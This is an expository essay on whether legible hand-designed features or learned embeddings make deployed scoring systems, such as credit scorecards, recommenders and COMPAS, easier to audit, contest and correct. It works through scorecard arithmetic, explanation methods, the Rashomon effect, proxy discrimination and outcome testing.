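# Hand-designed features versus learned representations as a basis for auditing deployed systems

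## Features, embeddings and what an audit has to establish

Banks, streaming services and welfare offices use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, which song comes next and whose benefit claim an official will check. Each model turns a record into a number that the operator acts on. In some systems, people chose and named every input, such as payment history, monthly income or a song's tempo. Such an input is a legible feature, meaning that a person defined it and that someone can check its value against the facts. In other systems, a model computes its own inputs from raw data such as clicks, audio or bank transactions. The result, called a learned representation or an embedding, is a vector, or list of numbers, and nobody gave its individual coordinates a meaning.

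Many people expect legible features to make a system easier to examine, challenge and repair. Researchers dispute whether they do, and how much accuracy an operator gives up by insisting on them. Much of the dispute depends on how each kind of system computes its output.

### How a scorecard works

A scorecard gives points for each attribute of an applicant and adds them up. Lenders still use scorecards widely. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) built two complete ones from a public data set of 150,000 borrowers. The developer first defines a bad outcome, in this case a payment more than 90 days late, and then cuts each attribute into ranges, called bins. Poretschkin and Naeven required every bin to hold at least 5% of borrowers and, with a few exceptions, risk to move in one direction from bin to bin. They left out age and number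 of dependents on ethical grounds.

Each bin then gets a weight of evidence (WoE), which compares how many of the good and the bad borrowers fall into it:

WoE = ln(share of all good borrowers in the bin ÷ share of all bad borrowers in the bin)

In a trial binning of monthly income, for example, the group earning 9,900 or more contained 13.7% of the good borrowers and 8.7% of the bad ones. Its WoE is therefore ln(1.56), or about 0.45. A bin with a WoE of zero is as risky as the whole sample.

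Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds a weight for each attribute so that the weighted sum predicts the logarithm of the odds of repayment. Odds of 50 to 1 mean fifty good borrowers for every bad one. Since few loan officers think in logarithms, the developer stretches and shifts the result onto a friendlier scale:

Score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

*Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (Sinay, Jiang and Jennings, 2025) gives an equivalent formula. The developer chooses how many points double the odds and what odds a reference score represents. If 20 points double the odds and a score of 600 represents odds of 50 to 1, the factor is 20 ÷ 0.693 = 28.85, because doubling the odds adds ln 2, or 0.693, to their logarithm. The offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 50, or about 487. A score of 620 then means odds of 100 to 1, and 580 means 25 to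 1.

The scorecard that Poretschkin and Naeven binned by hand has six attributes. It also uses a scale on which every 20 points doubles the odds. A hypothetical applicant would score as follows.

| Attribute | Applicant's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 4,200 | −2 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 45% | 0 |
| Payments 30–59 days late | 1 | −14 |
| Payments 60–89 days late | 0 | +3 |
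| Payments 90 or more days late | 0 | +6 |
| Mortgages and other property loans | 1 | +3 |
| Total | | −4 |

These points are added to or subtracted from a baseline. Poretschkin and Naeven used a flat 600, without tying it to odds of 50 to 1. If 600 points is to mean odds of 50 to 1, a rough baseline is the odds in their training data, about 14 to 1, which the formula converts to 563 points. The applicant then scores 559, which corresponds to odds of about 12 to 1, or a 7.6% chance of default. With no late payment on file, the applicant would have had +8 in the third row instead of −14, for a score of 581 and odds of about 26 to 1.

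Szepannek (2020) points out in *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* that anyone can do this sum by hand. Reading the points as causes is riskier. Taken alone, the WoE for one such late payment (−0.882) would be worth about −25 points. The regression cut that to −14, presumably because the other attributes carry some of the same information. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) warn in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that when features overlap, a coefficient is no longer enough to show what its feature contributes.

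Developers compare models mostly by how well they rank people. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (for example a defaulter) above a random negative one. On a credit scorecard, a lower score means higher risk. Suppose two borrowers who defaulted had scored 540 and 585, and three who repaid had scored 560, 600 and 620. The defaulter has the lower score in five of the six possible pairs (all but 585 against 560), so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Credit analysts often quote the Gini coefficient instead, which is 2 × (AUC − 0.5), or 0.67 in this example.

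Poretschkin and Naeven's hand-binned scorecard reached an AUC of 0.8502 on held-out borrowers, and their scorecard with bins chosen by an algorithm reached 0.8517. The second scorecard has more bins, but a person can read it in the same way, so using a learning algorithm does not by itself make a model unreadable. Poretschkin and Naeven also caution that AUC can look good while a model does poorly on rare cases, which in lending are the defaulters.

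### How an embedding system works

A music service has a record of which listeners played which tracks. Matrix factorization, a long-established method for such data, gives every user a vector u and every item a vector v of the same length. The training procedure adjusts all these vectors together until they reproduce the record as well as they can. The predicted interest of a user in an item is the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying coordinate by coordinate and adding:

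score = u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ

If u = (2, 1) and v = (1, 3), the score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. It is tempting to look for a meaning in the first coordinate, perhaps a taste for fast songs. The primer *Recommender Systems* (2023) notes that these factors need not match any property a person would recognise. In the dot-product model the problem goes deeper, because the coordinates can change completely while every score stays put. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection, for which QᵀQ = I. Apply it to both vectors:

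(Qu) · (Qv) = (Qu)ᵀ(Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv

uᵀQᵀQv = uᵀv = u · v

Rotating the two example vectors by 90 degrees gives (−1, 2) and (−3, 1). The score is still 3 + 2 = 5, but the user's first coordinate has changed from 2 to −1. If the operator applies the same rotation to all user and item vectors, every recommendation stays the same. The training data cannot determine which version is correct, since the fit depends only on the scores. The usual penalty on long vectors cannot either, because rotation preserves length. *Recommendations with Sparse Comparison Data* (2025) states that, in a related model, one can identify the true features only up to an orthogonal transformation. A single coordinate therefore has no fixed meaning for an auditor to discover.

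Instead of interpreting coordinates, an auditor might ask which items the system treats as alike. This is commonly measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Rotation leaves it unchanged, but Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that in some linear models it is still arbitrary. For example, two items at (1, 3) and (3, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.60. Dividing the first coordinate of every item by ten and multiplying the first coordinate of every user by ten leaves all the scores the same but raises the similarity of the two items to 0.97. Whether training allows this rescaling depends on the penalties it uses. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that the training objective is at fault, and that forcing all vectors to length one prevents the rescaling. That seems right,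 and it makes the similarities usable, but the coordinates are still arbitrary because rotating a vector doesn't change its length.

Some direction in the embedding space may still closely track tempo or another property, and rotation moves that direction without destroying it. The proof also covers only the dot-product model. Many deep networks apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which breaks the symmetry, so an engineer cannot freely rotate their inner layers without changing the output. But nobody assigned those coordinates a meaning either, so an auditor would have to establish one by experiment.

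### Readable inputs and simple formulas

People often call a model "interpretable" without separating two properties that vary independently: whether a person can read the quantities that go into the final formula, and whether the formula itself is simple.

| | Simple formula | Complex formula |
|---|---|---|
| **Legible features** | Scorecard | Gradient-boosted trees on named features |
| **Learned representation** | Linear model on top of embeddings | Transformer on raw events |

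Gradient-boosted trees are sums of hundreds of small decision trees. Every input has a name, but no one can follow the whole sum. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reports that lenders who want high accuracy commonly use these models, often with a post hoc explanation, which is an account of a decision produced by a separate method after training. Logistic models remain the reference point for regulators. The customer may not be able to tell which kind is in use, because a boosted-tree model's output can be put onto an ordinary credit-score scale, as Sinay and colleagues did, with about 30 points to double the odds.

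The bottom left cell, a linear model on embeddings, is misleading because the model has the same form as a scorecard's regression, a weighted sum of inputs. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) fitted such models to embeddings of customers' banking histories at the fintech company Revolut. An auditor can print every weight and still learn nothing from the statement that coordinate 317 raised an applicant's risk. The rotation argument also applies, since rotating the weights and the embeddings together leaves each prediction unchanged. Mumuni and Mumuni illustrate the general point with images, where a linear model over pixels is simple but a single pixel does not help explain the decision.

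A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can work directly on a sequence of events. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, lists such transaction models from Revolut, Visa, Nubank and Featurespace. The raw events are readable, since a customer can recognise a card payment and say whether it happened. The network then turns the events into vectors, which are opaque. Concept bottleneck models, neural networks that first predict named concepts and then use them to make the decision, are an attempt to put readable quantities back between the raw data and the decision.

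A model in the top left cell can still be hard to audit. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) show a loan-default model that is a single, fully visible equation over 42 named features but is still cumbersome to inspect or explain. They reduce it to a rule over seven features, which is easy to read but omits most of the features and the strength of each remaining effect.

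Disclosure is a separate matter again. A lender can keep a six-row scorecard secret, and a company can publish every parameter of a transformer. An auditor with black-box access can submit inputs and observe outputs, while one with white-box access can also inspect the model's parameters and code. (Mumuni and Mumuni use "white box" differently, for models that are simple by design.)

### Three tasks for three kinds of people

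Lumadjeng and colleagues observe that when a lender rejects an applicant, it may have to explain the decision to a customer, an auditor or a supervisor. These people want different things from a system, so a design that helps one may do little for another.

An audit examines whether a system breaks a stated standard, and why. One such standard, which Szepannek says regulation may require, is that applicants must not gain by withholding information. Poretschkin and Naeven's hand-binned demonstration scorecard would fail this standard because it gives +2 points for a missing income and −2 for an income of 4,200. An auditor with white-box access can see this in the points table within a minute. An auditor with black-box access could find the same gap by submitting the same application with and without the income, but would have to think of the test beforehand. That test would also work on boosted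 trees or a transformer, if the operator's system accepts a blank. Legible features make auditing easier if, with equal time and access, auditors find more of the real faults, raise fewer false alarms and more often trace a fault to its cause.

Contesting means that the person affected by a particular decision challenges it or the data behind it. Suppose the applicant's late payment was a bank's clerical error. The applicant needs to learn that the lender counted it, prove that it was wrong, and know whether it mattered. On the scorecard, it lowered the score by 22 points, enough to change the outcome if the lender's cut-off is 570. If the lender uses a transformer on raw events, the applicant can still dispute the payment but has no table showing how much it affected the score. Contesting is easier when more people with a wrong decision get it reversed, and when they need less time and expertise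 to do so. An explanation that leaves people feeling better informed but changes no outcomes does not make contesting easier.

The operator is responsible for correction, which means changing the system to remove a known fault without introducing new ones. On the hand-binned card, the operator could close the missing-income loophole with one edit that gives a blank the same −3 points as the lowest income bin. But about a fifth of the borrowers in the training data had no income on record, and 5.5% of them defaulted, against 6.7% of the whole sample. The edit would therefore lower the scores of a large group of people who were slightly safer than average. Correction is easier when the operator can remove a fault with less work and can find side effects like this one before the change reaches customers.

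## The case for building on attributes people can read

The operator of the hand-binned scorecard could find its loophole, and foresee the harm in closing it carelessly, because the points table is the whole model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models like this one, and opposes the growing reliance on explaining black boxes after the fact. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. A model is interpretable if its developer has restricted its form so that people can use it or so that it is consistent with what experts know, and the right restriction varies by field.

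Rudin, who has worked in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, reports never having found a high-stakes problem that needed a full black box. One possible rule would forbid black boxes for certain decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker rule would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Why an explanation can be wrong about its model

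If an explanation matched the black box in every case, the operator could use the explanation instead. An explanation worth having alongside the model must therefore differ from it in some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a rejected applicant cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case.

A model can match a system's outputs without showing how the system computes them. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model can imitate the scores while using different inputs from COMPAS. This objection leaves open whether the scores harmed Black defendants.

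Rudin's argument applies only partly to explanations of single decisions. SHAP, one of the most common methods, takes the gap between a person's score and the average score and divides it among the features, so the parts add up exactly to the gap. But Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, point out that a fabricated division could add up to the same total.

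Even an accurate division of a score among features can mislead when the features interact. Suppose a lender's model adds 30 points of risk only if an applicant has both a late payment and a nearly full credit card. For an applicant with both, erasing the late payment removes 30 points, and so does paying off the card, so the two effects sum to 60 although the pair added only 30. SHAP gives each feature 15 points when the baseline is someone with neither problem. Both sets of figures are correct but measure different things, and an applicant who reads "late payment: 15" will not learn that erasing it would remove all 30. This cannot happen on a scorecard, because each row has the same effect whatever the other rows contain.

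In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of data scientists told Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues that they ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work. That share could be high even if the conflicts affect few decisions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

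An operator can also fool these methods. LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of a person's record, has the model score them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Many of the copies look unlike any real person's record, and Slack and colleagues exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They built a model that first classifies a record as real or altered, then discriminates only on the records it classifies as real. The explanations therefore tend to reflect its non-discriminatory behaviour. An auditor with the code could find the switch, so the trick is most dangerous when the operator allows only black-box access. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues also list vulnerability to attack among the weaknesses of explanation methods in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), and add that developers can seldom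 tell from an explanation what to change.

### Typing errors, missing facts and what builders learn

Computing a COMPAS score takes more than 130 inputs. If each input independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, compared with about 6% for the six-attribute scorecard. Rudin reports that such typing errors have sometimes decided bail outcomes.

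This is a good argument for short forms but a weaker one against opacity, since a published model with 130 inputs would be prone to the same errors. One error among 130 answers may also matter less than one among six, where a late payment recorded by mistake took 22 points off the applicant's score. Rudin says that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. Experts designed it without machine learning, and it is a black box only because it is secret. Legible features help here because a defendant who sees the completed form can spot a wrong answer.

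Rudin gives a rule list that an algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, and a clerk has to enter only a person's age, sex and number of prior offences.

Readable inputs also show what a score leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to consider it separately, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to. A judge with the rule list can see that it doesn't include the current charge.

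Rudin's last argument comes from a project, begun in 2007, to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records from the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, no algorithm beat another by more than about 1%. The team showed its logistic regression models to power engineers, whose comments exposed problems in the data. Fixing those problems improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm had. This account is plausible, but no second team tried the same thing with a black box and explanations, so it is hard to say how much of the gain depended on a readable model.

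### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

These advantages would matter less if readable models predicted badly. Rudin expects them to predict well mainly because many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

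{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }

Here L is a model's average error on the training data, "best" is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error the developer will accept. If the best model has an error of 0.20 and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in F with an error of up to 0.21.

A toy calculation shows why the size of this set matters. Suppose a fraction r of all the models in F are good, and k simple models lie scattered among them at random. The chance that at least one simple model is good is

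1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

With 500 simple models, the chance is 99.3% if r = 1% and 4.9% if r = 0.01%. Semenova and colleagues prove similar theorems, but they call the random scattering artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random.

Their more realistic theorem replaces the lottery with two conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model within some distance δ, and a small change to a model must produce only a small change in its error, at most K times the distance. It follows that some simple model satisfies

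L(simple) ≤ L(best) + Kδ

If Kδ is no larger than θ, that simple model belongs to the Rashomon set. A bigger set can contain more separate neighbourhoods, each with its own simple model, so the developer has more to choose from. If the simple models are all far from the good complex ones, δ is large and the inequality guarantees almost nothing. Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, so they suggest an indirect sign: if very different algorithms perform about equally well on a data set, its Rashomon set is probably large.

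*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) offers a reason to expect that simple models will often be about as accurate as complex ones in lending or criminal justice. Of two borrowers with identical files, one may default because of bad luck. This randomness makes a model's error on past cases a less reliable guide to its error on new ones. Flexible models fit the randomness and do badly on new cases, so the developer switches to a simpler class of models, where a larger fraction perform nearly as well as the best one.

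The argument doesn't carry over to problems without such noise. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that complex neural networks dominate vision and language. "Simple" here covers additive models and carefully optimised decision trees that fit on a sheet of paper, as well as linear formulas. Rudin's favourite example comes from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score. Hoadley found that every model with between 27 and 36 characteristics performed the same on test data, and that a scorecard slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 connection weights.

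Rudin's claim is about structured data that already has meaningful features, so the models being compared all start from the same table. A transformer that reads every card payment starts with much more information than six summary attributes. If the summaries omit something useful, even the best simple model built on them may predict much worse than the transformer, and δ may be large. The Rashomon argument therefore supports choosing a scorecard over boosted trees trained on the same features, but it doesn't show that legible features predict as well as a learned representation.

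When many models perform well, it is hard to read meaning into any one of them. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared credit models of similar accuracy by scrambling one variable at a time. Scrambling the share of revolving credit in use raised a logistic regression's error by 23% but did not change the error of a two-layer additive model, which relied more on recent credit inquiries. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model out of many.

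A scorecard, too, may be only one of many equally accurate models. An auditor need not worry about how arbitrary the choice was, because the audit concerns what the deployed model does. But an applicant who spends a year paying down a card balance has reason to worry, since the lender may by then have switched to an equally accurate model that ignores the balance. Rudin and colleagues see the variety mainly as freedom to choose a model with other desirable properties. A lender could search the Rashomon set, the group of models with nearly the same accuracy, for one in which an extra late payment never improves the score. For some data sets, software can now list every good small decision tree.

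### Readable to whom?

Zachary Lipton objected in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) that a linear model may need many heavily engineered features to match a neural network, and may then be no easier to understand than the network, despite its simple form. The 42-feature loan equation is a mild case because each feature has a name, but even Hoadley's 27 to 36 characteristics are more than most people can keep in mind.

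Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues built and explained systems for working professionals. In *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022), they argue that a model is only as interpretable as its features, and that even a regression can be impossible to understand if its features are obscure. They also find the phrase "interpretable feature" too vague, and judge a feature by whether its form helps a domain expert who has to act on it. Experts in different jobs may need different properties. Features in a form that suits the algorithm often have to be converted back before anyone can use them.

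A credit scorecard's regression works with weights of evidence, which the scorecard converts into points. The conversion is easy to miss because a borrower sees only a late payment and the points deducted for it.

A plain name doesn't guarantee that anyone can check the value. The credit data that Rudin and colleagues used contain a variable called ExternalRiskEstimate, and their boosted trees relied on it more than on either of the other two variables reported. As its name indicates, this is a risk estimate from an outside source, so a model whose inputs all have names can still take its most important one from another model. A borrower can check a late payment against a bank statement but has no such record for checking the estimate.

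Rudin's side can reasonably answer Lipton by looking for a shorter model. On four financial data sets, Lumadjeng and colleagues found that dropping the weaker features caused almost no loss in predictive performance. The finance professionals and AI researchers they asked to assess the simplified versions found them easier to read, but preferences among the formats varied with professional background. A lender may therefore need one format for its risk department and another for its customers. The assessment measured how readable people thought the rules were, so it doesn't show that they would catch a fault in one.

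### How much an explanation preserves

Selbæk and Hammer's September 2026 study is the most direct recent challenge to Rudin. They reasoned that if an explanation accurately describes how a model uses its features, the model's predictions should be recoverable from it. For each feature, they drew a curve of its effect as given by the explanation. To predict a new case, they read one value off each curve and added the values. They fitted only the overall level, so that fitting could not compensate for a poor explanation. They tested four kinds of black-box model on 13 real data sets.

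| Predictor | AUC on real outcomes | Share of variation in the black box's output reproduced (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 | – |
| Spline additive model, fitted to outcomes | 0.900 | – |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 0.798 |
| Linear model, fitted to outcomes | 0.883 | – |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 0.540 |

The spline additive model, which sums one smooth curve per feature, is an interpretable competitor to the black box. It is trained directly on the outcomes and does not explain the black box. The black box ranks about 83 of every 1,000 pairs in the wrong order, the spline model 100 and the SHAP reconstruction 105. Selbæk and Hammer say their results are some evidence against Rudin's view, because an operator could keep the black box's accuracy and still convey nearly as much as the interpretable model would have shown.

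This is a convincing reply to the charge that explanations are empty, at least for SHAP. But the last column shows that a predictor rebuilt from SHAP misses about a fifth of the variation in the black box's output. Rudin and colleagues had given a reason to expect this. Real outcomes are noisy, so a simpler model can predict them about as well as a complex one. The black box's own output has no noise, so any simplification shows up as error. Lumadjeng and colleagues saw the same pattern when their shortened rules still predicted well but no longer reproduced the original equation faithfully.

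An auditor is usually more interested in the last column, because the job is to establish what this system does to people. The missing part includes interactions between features. If a lender's model penalised late payments only in certain postcodes, separate curves for late payments and postcodes could not show it. The test also used global summaries, whereas a rejected applicant receives an explanation of one decision. Nobody had built the black boxes to deceive. None of the 13 data sets concerned lending or welfare. They included wine quality, spam and heart disease, and Selbæk and Hammer had dropped a credit data set because too many of its columns took only two values.

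They acknowledge that an explanation spread over forty features would do well on their test but be useless to a practitioner, and that a fidelity score does not measure auditability, recourse or contestability. Their figures also suggest that an operator who thinks the SHAP curves tell people enough might do better to replace the black box with the spline model. The spline model predicts slightly better than those curves do, and its own curves show exactly how it decides. On these data, the replacement would put 17 more pairs in every 1,000 in the wrong order than the black box does.

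## The case for testing outcomes instead of reading inputs

Rudin assumes that people can judge a model better if they can read it. Discrimination is one of the main things they would want to judge, but Talia Gillis (2022) argues in *The Input Fallacy* that reading a lender's inputs cannot settle whether the lender discriminates. Gillis, a law professor at Columbia University, cites a 2019 complaint about the Apple Card. A man had received a credit limit twenty times as high as his wife's, and Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, replied that its algorithms did not know anyone's gender. That may well have been true, but other facts about an applicant can reveal gender, so a model can treat women differently even if gender is not among its inputs.

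US fair lending law has dealt with two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or marital status. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group without a good enough business reason. Gillis observes that lawyers have looked for both mainly by examining inputs. Outcome testing instead judges a system by its decisions and their results across groups, without examining its inputs or workings.

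### How a dropped input comes back

A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a forbidden or removed one. A little algebra shows how a model comes to rely on proxies without anyone intending it. Suppose that risk depends on two features:

risk = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + error

The law forbids the use of x₁, so the lender drops it. If x₁ tends to rise with x₂, then x₁ = d × x₂ + remainder, where d is the slope of x₁ on x₂ and the remainder is unrelated to x₂. Substituting this into the first line gives

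risk = (b₂ + b₁d) × x₂ + (error + b₁ × remainder)

A regression on x₂ alone therefore gives x₂ a coefficient of b₂ + b₁d. If b₁ is 0.8, b₂ is 0.3 and d is 0.5, the coefficient rises from 0.3 to 0.7, and more than half of the weight on the permitted feature comes from the forbidden one.

A scorecard can absorb the effect of an omitted attribute as easily as a neural network can. Poretschkin and Naeven left age out of their scorecards. If age helps to predict default and older people have fewer late payments, the points for late payments will partly reflect age. An auditor who reads 0.7 off the model cannot split it into 0.3 for the feature itself and 0.4 for the omitted x₁. With the values of x₁ for a sample of borrowers, the auditor could refit the model with both features and see the coefficient fall back to 0.3. So the auditor mainly lacks data on the forbidden attribute, and a more readable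 model would not supply it. Readable features do help with the next step, because a lender can act on the finding that late payments partly stand in for age, but can do little with the same finding about coordinate 317 of an embedding.

Removing the proxies as well sounds like the obvious remedy. The difficulty is that many weak ones can add up. Imagine two groups of equal size and 20 permitted features, each of which differs between the groups by 0.3 standard deviations. If the features are normally distributed and independent within each group, the AUC for telling the groups apart from n of them is

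AUC = Φ(0.3 × √n ÷ √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. One feature gives 0.58, which is barely better than guessing, and its correlation with group membership is only about 0.15. All 20 together give 0.83. If the lender throws out ten of them, the other ten still give 0.75.

### A simulated mortgage lender

Gillis tested whether the other variables in a mortgage file can be used to predict one that has been removed. The data covered about 3,000 Boston mortgage applications from 1990. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had added survey data on the applicants' finances, jobs and properties, which brought the file to more than 40 variables, including race, age and marital status. Gillis removed age and tried to predict from the other variables whether an applicant was above or below the median age for the area. The AUC was 0.84 for age and 0.90 for marital status. The variables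 are mostly traditional mortgage data, and a lender with data on shopping or phone use could presumably predict these traits more accurately.

The next exercise, on prices, required data on defaults, which the file does not record. Gillis fitted a model of which applications the lenders had rejected, using about 50 characteristics but not race or ethnicity, and rescaled its output to match a published default rate. This gave each applicant a probability of default, which Gillis used to simulate defaults. Gillis then trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the simulated defaults of 2,000 applicants and applied it to 2,000 others. The forest did not use race, but it predicted higher risks for minority applicants than for white ones. When Gillis also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the gap between the two groups' median predicted risks shrank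 but did not close. It shrank partly because a model with fewer variables gives everyone more similar predictions.

The first exercise is stronger evidence because it uses only real data. In the second, race had no direct effect on the simulated defaults, so the remaining gap shows that the groups differ in other characteristics that predict default, or in correlates of those characteristics. It doesn't show that the forest inferred anyone's race and used it. The simulated defaults may also reflect the lenders' prejudices. If lenders in 1990 discriminated against applicants by race, a model of their rejections that leaves out race will have shifted some of race's effect onto other features, as in the formula above. Gillis says that the exercise demonstrates a method and supports no claims about actual defaults.

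Being able to predict a characteristic is also different from using it. Gillis accepts that when race is only a proxy for something like wealth, a model with good data on wealth does not need race. The worry is greater for age and marital status, which may affect repayment directly and which a model can infer more precisely as the data improve.

The AUCs in Gillis's article contradict one of its examples. Gillis states that ordinary mortgage variables predict whether a borrower is Black more accurately than zip-code areas do, even though US lawyers treat zip codes as the classic proxy for race. But the reported AUCs are 0.86 for the zip-code areas and 0.79 for the mortgage variables. The two labels may be swapped. If the figures are correct as printed, the mortgage variables still predict race fairly well, but the example no longer shows that intuition picks out the wrong proxies.

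A stricter regulator could let lenders use only inputs from an approved list. In the simulation, a forest restricted to a few traditional variables, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, predicted default less accurately than one with the full set. Gillis is more concerned about who would lose access to credit. About 11% of US adults had no credit record in 2010, and another 8.3% had records that a common model could not score. Rent payments might show that some of them are creditworthy. In 2019, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported that the algorithmic lender Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average rates 16% lower. These figures came from Upstart's own analysis.

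Removing race from a model can even widen the gap between groups' predictions. In another made-up example, two groups are equally able to repay, but colleges discriminate against one of them, so lacking a degree is weaker evidence that its members won't repay. A model that ignores race treats a missing degree the same way for everyone and overstates the minority group's risk. Adding race to the model brings the two groups' predictions closer together.

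Gillis therefore proposes that a regulator run a lender's finished pricing rule on hypothetical borrowers before any real customer gets a price. The regulator could check whether borrowers in similar circumstances pay the same, or whether the new rule widens the gap that traditional pricing produced. Someone still has to decide which circumstances count as similar. If similarity includes having the same credit score, the test would exclude any disparity that credit scores explain. Gillis admits that this choice is a value judgement, and it looks rather like choosing permitted inputs, except that the lender may still use other inputs, such as rent payments, if the results pass. Gillis sets no pass mark, because people disagree about what discrimination law is meant to achieve, so a regulator would have to set one before auditing.

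### Fairness and simplification

Gillis's argument applies to simple and complex models alike. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, accept that a simple model may be easier to audit but prove that simplifying reduces fairness as well as accuracy.

In their model, each applicant belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. An applicant's true merit f(x) depends only on the features x, but the better combinations of features are more common in A. Formally, if f(x) > f(x′), the ratio of A members to D members is higher among people with features x than among people with x′. A simple rule sorts applicants into cells, each of which fixes the values of some features and ignores the rest, and assigns everyone in a cell its average merit. At least one cell must contain people of different merit. Short decision trees and tables that leave out variables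 both work this way. The decision-maker accepts applicants in descending order of assigned merit. Efficiency is the average true merit of those accepted, and equity is the share of them who come from D.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple rule, some other rule is at least as good on both measures at every acceptance rate and strictly better on both at some rate. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group D. Applicants who always pay their rent on time have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, and the others have a 60% chance. Sixty applicants in A always pay on time, compared with 30 in D. The table compares three ways of making 30 loans.

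| Rule | Expected repayment | Share of loans going to D |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rent and choose at random | 73.5% | 50% |
| Put the 30 reliable rent payers in D first | 90% | 100% |
| Count rent in the same way for everyone | 90% | 33% |

The second rule beats the first on both measures, as the theorem implies. It follows the method of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's proof, which splits off members of D who are better than their cell's average, or members of A who are worse. But it rewards paying rent on time only in group D, and a lender that did this by race would be engaging in disparate treatment. The third rule, which treats the groups alike, is more accurate than the first but gives D fewer loans. So the theorem doesn't show that adding features to a race-blind model will help the disadvantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow rules to use group membership partly because the groups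 need not be legally protected ones and might, for example, be regions.

Their second result is a more serious problem for simple models. When the lender ignores rent, members of A repay 78% of the time and members of D 69%, so the lender can gain by favouring A. Once the lender counts rent, group membership doesn't help predict repayment. Leaving out a useful feature has therefore created a reason to discriminate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records, which found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws came in.

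The theorem does not strictly apply to an ordinary scorecard, because adding up points need not give each cell its true average. The loss also comes from merging different people into one cell rather than from using named features, since boosted trees on named features do very little of this merging.

### Rules that people can read but not make sense of

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), distinguish two complaints that critics of algorithms often conflate. A rule may be inscrutable, meaning it has too many interacting parts for anyone to follow, or nonintuitive, meaning people can follow it but cannot see why it should hold.

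Gillis's example of a lender that considers whether an applicant has an Android phone fits the second complaint. A scorecard could include this as a single row worth a few points, which any customer could read. Buying a different phone would not make the customer more likely to repay, so the row must stand in for something else. That might be income, age or race, and the points table doesn't show which. Restricting lenders to simple models would not solve this problem. Selbst and Barocas also want developers to document how they built a model and why they made the choices they did, since the people who chose to include phone type are the ones who know why.

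A readable row at least prompts someone to ask for the reason. If the phone type were combined with a thousand other signals in an embedding, an auditor might never think to ask.

### An outcome test on real loans

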